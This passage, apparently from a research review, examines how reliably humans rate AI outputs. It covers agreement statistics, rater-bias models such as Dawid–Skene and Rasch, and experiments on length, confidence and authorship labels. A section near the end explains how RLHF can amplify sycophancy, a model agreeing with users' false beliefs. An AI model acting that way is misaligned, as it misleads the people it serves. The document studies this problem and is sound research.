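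How much agreement is enough also depends on how the scores are used. With an ICC of 0.30, one rater's score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, but the average score from twenty such raters has a reliability of about 0.90.

### Agreement in AI evaluation

Early studies of preference labels found modest agreement. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that the raters who supplied the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022) reported that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time. Two raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.46 and 0.26.

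More recent studies often use experts, but experts do not clearly agree with each other more. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues had people from the relevant occupations compare work products without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. Agreement between these graders was about 71%.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) covers a much larger set of judgements. In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, 186 physicians judged whether responses met particular rubric criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. The disagreement rate was 30.0% for criteria about seeking more context and 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty. The agreement rate of 77.5% is higher than InstructGPT's, but the physicians also passed 77% of the responses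 they judged. Two people who passed responses at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so the equivalent kappa is only about 0.36.

Engineers who compare agent transcripts do about as well. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) recruited three software engineers and three computer science researchers to compare customer-service transcripts for friendliness, clarity or whether the agent had solved the customer's problem. They worked in two panels of three, each judging 75 pairs of transcripts. Any two members of a panel agreed 67.6% of the time on average, and alpha was 0.35 overall. All three members chose the same transcript in 51% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.63 between pairs of annotators, which suggests that a study with only two of them could have reported very different levels of agreement depending on which two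 it used.

Agreement is often lowest when clinicians score the overall quality of advice. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI replies to people describing mental-health problems. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with written descriptions, and practised together for 90 minutes beforehand. Their agreement, measured by ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. With all the scales pooled, the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. Scores diverged more on replies about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want a dependable verdict, than on replies about ADHD.

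In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated 288 answers to questions about diabetes. For overall quality, agreement between single ratings, measured by ICC(2,1), was 0.154 for the chatbot's answers and 0.045 for answers clinicians had written, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaging three ratings raised reliability to only 0.354 and 0.125.

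Other panels agree closely. Nine people scored 300 AI responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average, with an ICC of 0.996 for the mean of all nine. No single figure describes how far human raters agree, because each figure comes from particular people scoring particular outputs with particular instructions.

### Agreement of raters with themselves

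Comparisons between raters can't isolate occasion noise, so researchers measure test–retest reliability, which is how consistently people answer when they see the same material again on a later day.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on memories of the user. Ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changed judgements may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, since there were so few comparisons, but it would also be expected if people waver most when two answers are close.

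The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, almost as often as people repeated them, but a model could do better. Suppose a rater has a settled preference and reports it correctly with the same probability each day. To agree with herself 74% of the time, she must report it correctly about 85% of the time (0.846² + 0.154² ≈ 0.74). A model that always predicted her settled preference would therefore match about 85% of her answers.

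Moral judgements also shift. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Participants changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session had 60 choices between two patients, who differed in details such as dependent children, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details in a new order. On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Tossing a coin would produce a rate of about 35%, so on the hardest choices the participants'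 rate was more than half that of random choice. The true figure for paid survey-takers may be higher, because two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions.

A changed answer may be a mistake or a change of mind, and a developer would want to ignore the mistakes and respect the changes of mind. To tell them apart, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked how far each person's models agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Constant random error wouldn't produce that pattern, so some participants probably changed how they made decisions. Some came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been bored by the fourth session and wanted a quick rule, but we can't tell which from the choices alone.

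### What agreement cannot establish

A shared bias doesn't lower reliability. Two copies of Ben, who scored answers by length alone, would have a kappa, an alpha and an ICC of 1. When all the raters in a study favour one side, they may also share a bias. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) had four raters score consultations without knowing whether an AI system or a human had conducted them. ICC(2,1) was only 0.53 to 0.57, but all four raters scored the AI higher. In 115 comparisons, the same rater scored both consultations on a case, and the AI's scored higher in 107 of them. Leaving out any one rater didn't change the ranking. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one eccentric rater, but it can't rule out that all four liked something irrelevant about the AI's style, because the remaining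 three would still share that preference.

Developers can also raise agreement in ways that make ratings worse. Suppose a team wants to know which of 100 replies would help a distressed user, and half of them would. Three counsellors judge independently, and each is right 75% of the time. Any two of them agree on 62.5% of replies (0.75² + 0.25²), for a kappa of 0.25. To raise agreement, the team writes a new rule that counts a reply as helpful if it includes a helpline number. Now everyone agrees on every reply. But if 30 of the 50 helpful replies and 25 of the 50 unhelpful ones include a number, the labels are right only 55% of the time. A majority vote of the three counsellors under the old approach would have been right 84% of the time.

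Asking raters to settle their differences before recording a score is similarly risky, since the more persuasive rater may be the one who is wrong. It also makes the agreement figure meaningless unless the researchers keep the original judgements, as *PairPref* did.

Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Sometimes raters disagree because the outputs are almost equally good or because there is too little evidence to judge them. When Chang and colleagues looked only at the 41 pairs of transcripts on which all three panel members felt certain, alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.545. Some of the disagreement therefore came from pairs that at least one member was unsure about.

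Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) traced low agreement on which sentences express an evaluation partly to guidelines that didn't specify whether implied evaluations counted. Annotators also labelled whole sentences, so the researchers couldn't tell which words each had reacted to. Narrower questions can help. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), scores for specific actions in a medical consultation were more reproducible than broad ratings of how clearly the clinician explained things or dealt with the patient's concerns.

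Researchers sometimes misidentify the cause of low agreement. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated AI-written health summaries. The averaged ICC was 0.653 for relevance but −0.088 for whether the reasoning was justifiable. The paper attributes the negative figure to each physician having a different threshold for what counts as justifiable. But it used a version of the ICC that leaves out stable differences in strictness, so differing thresholds alone wouldn't explain the result. Either the physicians ranked the summaries differently, or the summaries hardly differed in how justifiable their reasoning was.

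Finally, raters may hold different standards, which sometimes vary with background or profession. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about whether a reply was clear enough about the AI's limits. Rater C gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Of the 170 replies that Rater A scored 4, Rater C scored 163 as 2. In an interview afterwards, Rater C explained giving high marks only to replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

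Alpha on this scale was −0.203. A consistent difference in severity can by itself make alpha negative, even if the raters don't rank the replies in opposite orders. For example, if A had given every reply a 4 and C had given every reply a 2, alpha would have been close to −1.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores represents nobody's judgement. The interviews support this for the scale on the AI's limits, although three people are too few to show how common such philosophies are among psychiatrists. Part of the disagreement also seems to come from an ambiguity in the rubric, which could have asked separately whether the reply contained an explicit reminder and whether the user needed one. A and C would probably have agreed on the first question, and their scores on the second would have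 shown how much they really differed.

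## Statistical models that separate the rater from the output

An agreement statistic measures how often raters differ, but not which of them is closer to the standard or whether one is harsher. With statistical rater models, researchers try to answer those questions by estimating both the quality of each output and the habits of each rater. This is easiest when some correct ratings are already known.

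### Reference items and signal detection

Suppose a developer hides 200 reference items among two raters' ordinary work. Experts have already found 100 of them flawed and 100 sound.

| | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Correct, out of 200 | Sensitivity, d′ | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 90 | 40 | 150 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Rater B | 60 | 10 | 150 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception. The theory assumes that each item makes some impression on the judge, who says yes if the impression is strong enough (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). Flawed outputs seem worse on average than sound ones, but some sound outputs seem worse than some flawed ones. A rater who lowers the threshold for flagging will therefore catch more flaws but also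 flag more sound outputs.

Flagging a flawed output is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. The two measures are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For Rater A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.53. For Rater B, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is also 1.53. A negative c means the rater flags readily. Rater A is therefore harsher than Rater B but just as good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

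The percentage of correct labels mixes the two qualities. Both raters are right 75% of the time on these items, but if only 5% of outputs were flawed, A would be right 61.5% of the time and B 88.5%. A developer might then dismiss A, even though A's threshold is the better one if missing a dangerous answer is far worse than rechecking a sound one. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that radiologists, after discovering that they disagreed partly because of their thresholds, were told to examine every image with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

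The formula for d′ assumes the impressions follow a normal curve in each group, with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the threshold, so two equally discerning raters with different thresholds may get different values of d′. Graded ratings can reveal this problem, but yes-or-no labels can't.

The results also depend on the reference items. A developer might choose outputs that can be checked against an outside fact, keep outputs on which several experts independently agree, or plant errors in sound outputs. All three methods can mislead. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, describe the "gold standards" used in machine learning as "often biased and almost always noisy". If experts were wrong about a tenth of the items they labelled flawed and a tenth of those they labelled sound, a perfect rater would appear to have a hit rate of 90%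 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a rater who shared the experts' mistakes would score better.

Keeping only the items on which experts agree tends to leave the easy ones, so raters may do worse on their ordinary work than on the test. Planted errors may be more obvious than the ones models make, and raters may recognise an item they have seen before. Small sets also give imprecise estimates of accuracy. A rater who gets 80 of 100 items right could plausibly have a true accuracy between about 72% and 88%.

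### Estimating error rates without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. They developed the method for medical records, where several clinicians may have recorded different answers for the same patient, but it also applies to safety labels.

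1. Guess the true label of each output. If two of three raters said "harmful", the output might start as 67% likely to be harmful.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate an error table for each rater. The table gives the probability that the rater says "harmful" when an output is harmful, and when it is safe. An output that is 67% likely to be harmful counts as two-thirds of a harmful output. Estimate the overall share of harmful outputs too.
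3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each output is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The formula for step 3 is:

P(true label is t) ∝ π_t × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

π_t is the share of outputs whose true label is t. C₁(t, y₁) comes from the first rater's table and is the probability that this rater gives the label y₁ when the truth is t. The symbol ∝ means that the results for all the possible labels still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

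Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* works through a case in which the method overturns a majority vote. In a safety-labelling version of that case, suppose 20% of outputs are harmful and three raters judge one output.

| | Says "harmful" when the output is harmful | Says "harmful" when it is safe | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | harmful |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | harmful |
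| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | safe |

The formula gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for "harmful" and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for "safe". The output is therefore only 11% likely to be harmful, although two of the three raters said it was. This is partly because few outputs are harmful. But even if half were, the probability would be just 34%, because Rater 3 rarely misses a harmful output and the other two often label safe outputs harmful.

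With the error tables, labels from biased raters can still be informative. If Rater A from the earlier example flags an output, the odds that it is flawed rise by a factor of 2.25 (0.90/0.40). If Rater B, who flags less readily, flags it, they rise by a factor of 6 (0.60/0.10). When A passes an output, the odds fall to a sixth of what they were, compared with four-ninths when B passes it. A's passes and B's flags are therefore the most informative labels. A rater who says "harmful" 90% of the time, whether or not the output is harmful, has no effect on the result.

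Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowd workers' labels for the meanings of 45 English words in sentences, with up to 25 workers labelling each sentence. These labels cost less than half as much as labels from trained annotators. For most sentences, the model assigned a very high probability to one meaning, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly.

That certainty depends on raters making their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. In practice, hard outputs can mislead many raters in the same way. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Han and colleagues developed their model to allow for items of varying difficulty. If the same ten raters judged many jokes like the one with the coded slur, which eight of them failed to recognise, the basic method would probably treat the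 majority's label as the truth and record the other two raters as prone to false alarms.

### Rater reliability in preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to preference labels. Each rater's table has three possible true labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. The researchers scored each rater's reliability by averaging the probabilities of a correct label in that rater's table. They discarded comparisons that the method classified as ties, and during training gave more weight to those on which reliable raters agreed.

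The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. Counting every rater equally produced ties in 12% of the comparisons, but the new method produced ties in 29%, so it treated many narrow majorities as too uncertain to teach a model which response was better. The average reliability score was 0.65, whereas a rater choosing at random among the three labels would score 0.33. Most of the raters with very low scores had labelled few comparisons, so the scores alone don't show that they were careless.

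The training results were encouraging but mixed. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the processed MultiPref labels won 46.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 43.7% after ordinary training. Removing only the comparisons that raters felt least confident about raised the figure to 45.2%, about half the gain. With the same training method, a Qwen model scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard with the reliability adjustment (77.1%) than without it (78.2%). A language model judges the benchmark, so a higher score is only indirect evidence that the inferred labels are better.

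A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as if it belonged to one person. Training improved on most measures there too, but this is weak evidence that the method corrected individual raters' habits.

The researchers argue that the method won't unfairly penalise raters who received ambiguous comparisons. It offers some protection, because it spreads the blame for a disagreement across raters when the true label is uncertain. But the error tables have no separate term for difficulty, so a rater who received mostly hard cases may still look unreliable. The method also assumes that every comparison has a true preference, so someone with an unusual but well-considered taste would get a low score for disagreeing with the others.

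### The many-facet Rasch model

Error tables suit labels such as "harmful" and "safe". For scores on a scale, researchers in educational testing often use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how severe each rater is:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

- P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score one level below. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of the higher score.
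- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. Outputs may find it harder to score well on accuracy than on fluency, for example.
- ρ is the rater's severity. A larger value means a harsher rater.
- τ is the threshold between the two scores. In some versions each rater has their own thresholds.

The simplest case has two categories, pass and fail. If δ and τ are zero, the probability of a pass is σ(θ − ρ), where σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model. An output of quality 1 then has these chances of passing:

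| Rater's severity, ρ | θ − ρ | Probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The same output passes almost nine times in ten with the lenient rater and half the time with the severe one. Severity matters less when one rater compares two responses, because it applies equally to both and cancels: (θ_A − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B. A preference for length doesn't cancel, because it helps only the longer response.

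The thresholds also describe a rater's tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. Suppose two raters score an output of quality 1 on a three-point scale. A rater with thresholds at −1 and 1 will give it the middle and top scores 47% of the time each. A rater with thresholds at −3 and 3 will give it the middle score 87% of the time and the top score 12% of the time.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used the model to reanalyse ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a simple rule that copied the first three sentences of an article. Fifteen trained raters supplied 6,312 ratings on seven-point scales for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.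 Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low figures to skewed scores, since many raters gave a large share of 7s.

Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while Raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be severe. Rater 10 also gave scores near the middle of the scale, and the researchers singled out that rater for closer examination.

Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the models. On average raw scores, T5 came first, a model trained on human-written news summaries came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, the human-feedback model and a smaller model trained in a similar way both ranked above T5 and the human-written summaries. Some of this change was not due to rater severity, because the larger human-feedback model had already reached second place in a related analysis that left out the rater terms.

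The adjusted ranking also compares average quality across separate fits of the Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source of summaries because they couldn't estimate a version that included source as a separate factor. Each fit has its own zero point, so the comparison requires an assumption about how severe the raters were in each. The results, which the researchers call a proof of concept, are good evidence that the treatment of raters can change a ranking, but weaker evidence that the new ranking is correct.

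A developer needs raters whose work overlaps. If one team rates only Chatbot X and another rates only Chatbot Y, a higher average for X could mean that X is better or that its raters are more lenient. Having three to five raters per output helps, but the two teams must also share some outputs or raters. With enough overlap, the developer can use the severity estimates to choose raters for retraining. One suggested rule flags the most severe 2.5% of raters and the most lenient 2.5%, but it would flag the same share of raters in an excellent team as in a poor one.

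### Adjusting a reward model to each rater

A reward model ordinarily learns a single standard from everyone's labels. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proposes a way to adapt its scores to the way each rater uses a scale, without retraining the model:

predicted rating = α × reward + β

The slope α describes how much the rater's scores spread out, and the offset β describes whether they run high or low. A rater who has scored only a few outputs provides little information about either. The method therefore pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters, which statisticians call shrinkage:

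adjusted value = w × rater's own estimate + (1 − w) × average for all raters

w = B / (B + V)

B is the variance of the true values between raters, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. Suppose that after five ratings, a rater seems to score 12 points above average, and B and V are both 100. The weight w is then 0.5, so the method adds 6 points. After 45 ratings, V falls to about 11 and w rises to 0.9, so if the estimate is still 12, the method adds almost 11 points.

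Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset in which participants scored AI responses from 0 to 100. On ratings not used to fit the adjustments, the typical prediction error fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, a reduction of 8.58% (95% interval 7.59 to 9.42%). Fitting each rater separately without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7, so most of the improvement came from treating raters individually.

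Adjusting the offsets alone reduced error by 7.46%. Error also fell when the reward scores were shuffled, so much of the improvement comes from knowing whether a rater usually gives high scores. The model still correctly predicted which of two responses a rater preferred 68.3% of the time, the same as before the adjustment, because an adjustment with a positive slope shifts or stretches a rater's scores but keeps them in the same order.

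Shrinkage also made predictions worse for 28.1% of the raters. It is especially likely to pull estimates too far towards the average for a person with few ratings and truly unusual habits. The method became useful on average once a rater had supplied about five ratings, but with about three it was worse than a common adjustment.

Error in these results is the difference between the predicted rating and the rating the person gave. If a rater unfairly marks down answers in Nigerian English, an accurate prediction will include that unfairness. The method can correct for differences in how people use a scale, but a lower prediction error doesn't make their judgements more warranted.

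### Why a shared severity is invisible

The Rasch model can identify a rater who is harsher than the others. It can't show whether all the raters are too harsh. To prove this, add any number m to the quality of every output and to the severity of every rater:

(θ + m) − δ − (ρ + m) − τ = θ − δ − ρ − τ

The two additions cancel, so every possible rating has the same probability as before. The old and new values therefore fit any set of ratings equally well, and collecting more ratings can't distinguish them.

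For example, the three raters in the earlier table had severities of −1, 0 and 1, and the output had a quality of 1. If the severities were 1, 2 and 3 and the quality were 3, the chances of a pass would still be 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Analysts therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether the output is mediocre and the raters are fair on average, or the output is good and the raters are harsh. By convention, they usually set the average severity to zero. A rater with a severity of zero is then typical of the group, which may itself be wrong.

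The same argument applies to a preference for long answers. Suppose every rater adds an amount b to the perceived quality of a long answer. The model can fit the ratings equally well by assuming that nobody has this preference and that every long answer really is better by b. If Ben adds 2 points on the model's scale and everyone else adds 0.5, a model with a length term for each rater could estimate the 1.5-point difference between Ben and the others, but not the 0.5 points that all the raters share.

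Dawid and Skene's method has a similar ambiguity. If an analyst swaps "harmful" and "safe" for every true label and changes the error tables to match, the model fits just as well. Analysts normally choose the version in which most raters are right more often than wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter therefore warn that the method fails when too many raters give the wrong answer on purpose.

Outside anchors can show which of the equally well-fitting estimates is right. If independent evidence shows that the output in the example has a quality of 3, the raters' severities must be 1, 2 and 3. One anchor is enough in this simple case because knowing one quality determines m. To detect a shared preference for length, a developer would need anchors of different lengths but equal quality. Reference items can serve as anchors, but if the experts who judged them also like long answers, the preference will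 remain hidden.

### The rater-strain hypothesis

A shared bias might also develop while people work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that sustained strain changes what raters reward. They predict that raters will come to favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user without conditions and delay practical advice. They offer an audit plan but no direct evidence that this has happened.

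Their calculation shows why even a modest effect might matter:

average preference = p₀ + f × s

Here p₀ is the probability of preferring a reply under ordinary conditions, f is the share of labels that raters give under strain, and s is the change in that probability caused by strain. If p₀ is 0.50, f is 0.20 and s is 0.15, the average probability becomes 0.53, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. In an idealised version of the last stage of training, with a weak penalty of 0.1 for drifting from the original model, that gap would multiply the odds of the favoured reply by about 3.3. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

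Shared working conditions would also make estimates less precise, because similar raters provide less independent information. Suppose 1,000 people supply one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels in the same group. Their labels would be about as informative as 48 independent ones. The average shift would still be 0.03.

Developers often check a reward model against labels held out from its training. If the same strained raters supplied those labels, the reward model could pass the check while reproducing their bias.

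The hypothesis most directly predicts that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this would require the companies' records of who rated what and when. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after researchers controlled for changes in topic, model and rubric.

Outsiders can look for traces in the models themselves. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and ambiguous safety cases, and at least five replies to each prompt from every model. The suspected style should be strongest on the emotional prompts. Their planned pilot uses three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, to check whether the proposed measures of style work. The pilot couldn't show that strained raters caused any difference between the versions, because the versions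 also differ in training data and methods. A company might also have made its commercial model warm on purpose.

A controlled experiment comparing the same people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions would provide better evidence, although Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that it would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants. Developers could also place comparable reference items at the start and end of ordinary shifts to show whether tired raters become less able to spot faults or less willing to report them. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold for reporting a fault has changed. Remedies for a changed threshold would not help inspectors who had become less able to see faults.

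## Experiments that change a feature that should not matter

An experiment based on the relevance test can reveal a bias that every rater shares, which ratings alone can't. The researcher makes a counterfactual pair, two versions of an output that differ in only one feature, and checks whether raters score them differently.

### The design and a worked case

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can return a used kettle. One version of the answer reads "You can return it within 30 days" and the other reads "I think you can return it within 30 days". The researcher randomly assigns each of 400 raters to one version, so harsh or tired raters are equally likely to land in either group. Every rater has the shop's returns policy to hand and judges whether the answer is acceptable, which means that it matches the policy.

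Of the 200 raters who see the confident version, 140 accept it (70%). Of the 200 who see the hedged version, 116 accept it (58%). The gap is 12 points, and its uncertainty depends on the size of the groups:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.048

95% interval = 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.048, or about 3 to 21 points

The wording very probably affected the ratings, but the effect could be slight or large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, the researcher would need about 250 raters per version. A gap of 6 points would require about 1,000. Even then, the result would apply only to one answer about a kettle. To learn whether raters favour confident wording in general, the researcher needs many pairs of answers on different subjects.

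The gap also doesn't show which group judged better. The confident wording led more raters to the right verdict if the policy allows the return, but to accept a false answer if it doesn't. A good set of pairs therefore includes both correct and incorrect answers.

### Confidence, length and style

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) ran an early test of confident wording in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed language models to write more and less assertive outputs and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people thought an output contained. But instructing a model to sound more confident may also change what it claims, so this comparison was less exact than the one between the two kettle answers.

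In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to change one feature of a response while holding its content fixed. They had GPT-4o rewrite each response to add extra length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. People compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because they might otherwise have reacted to some other trace of the rewriting, such as smoother grammar.

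For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged most of the features, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions were technical. The vagueness result is weaker because these researchers knew what the study was testing.

The majority of people chose the longer, padded response in only 33.7% of pairs and the one with more jargon in 20.9%. The four reward models in the study chose these responses 60.1% and 47.5% of the time on average. Both people and reward models strongly preferred responses with lists.

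Long answers in ordinary preference data often contain more useful information, an advantage the experiment tried to remove. This could explain why these results seem to conflict with the common complaint that raters like long answers. Ordinary data can also be misleading about jargon. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other response had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may also notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two responses.

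Individual votes on length were very noisy. The study's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so it can't fall below 67%. For length it was 71.9%, which implies that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the pairs. Some of the disagreements between a reward model and the human majority may therefore reflect noise in the votes. The evidence for an overall dislike of padding is stronger, because the majority preferred the padded response in only 33.7% of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, and the 95% interval of about 25% to 44% is entirely below 50%.

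### Agreement with the user's views

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. The first finding is a correlation, and the responses that matched the user's views may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't control.

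Bharadwaj and colleagues directly varied how agreeable a response was. People chose the more agreeable version only about half the time, while language models used as judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. However, the rewriting mainly changed tone, by adding validation and echoing the user's language, so the experiment can't show whether people reward agreement with a false belief.

If raters do reward it, training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a formula for the change. In the simplest case, the user's prompt implies something false, and the model either agrees or corrects it:

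change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

- p is the probability that the model agrees before this stage of training.
- m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses, where r is the reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards.
- m₀ is the same average over correcting responses.
- Z is the average over all responses.

Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If every correcting response has a reward of 0, every agreeing response has a reward of 0.41, and β is 5, then m₀ is 1 and m₁ is about 7.6. A model that agreed with 30% of false beliefs before training would agree with about 76% afterwards. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 7%, because p(1 − p) is very small when a model almost always gives the correction.

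When training optimises strongly for reward, a few responses that agree with the user and get extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy, even if corrections get higher rewards on average. Shapira and colleagues also ran computational experiments, in which reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They trace the gap to biased preference labels. The evidence from Sharma and Bharadwaj is mixed on how often human raters have that bias.

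### Telling readers that an AI wrote the text

An authorship label is the easiest feature to change on its own, because the text can stay identical. Whether authorship should count depends on the standard, but these experiments can measure how much it affects judgements.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments on creative writing, run between March 2023 and June 2024. The experiments involved about 27,000 participants, and disclosing AI involvement lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human qualities and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty. The last experiment used prize-winning stories by human writers. Saying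 that an AI had written them lowered their appeal by 0.39 points, as did saying that a person had used AI.

The results of a smaller experiment seem to conflict with this. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 300 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude, an AI model, and analysed the answers of 254. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 from readers who saw a human author's name, 4.52 from those who saw Claude's name and 4.37 from those who saw no author. These differences could easily be due to chance.

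The two results are compatible. A 6.2% penalty on a score of 4.72 would be 0.29 points, well within the 95% interval for the difference between the human and AI labels (about −0.24 to 0.64). Todasco and Cesare say their study was too small to detect effects of the size they observed. They also left out 43 people who couldn't remember the author label, and these people were more common in one group than in the others. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

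The label strongly affected how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human author and 6 for the AI. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. But the researchers randomised the label, not the guess, so people may have enjoyed the story first and then assumed that it took longer. Similarly, *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit the artworks they liked to human artists, but only an experiment that changes either liking or believed authorship could show which influences the other.

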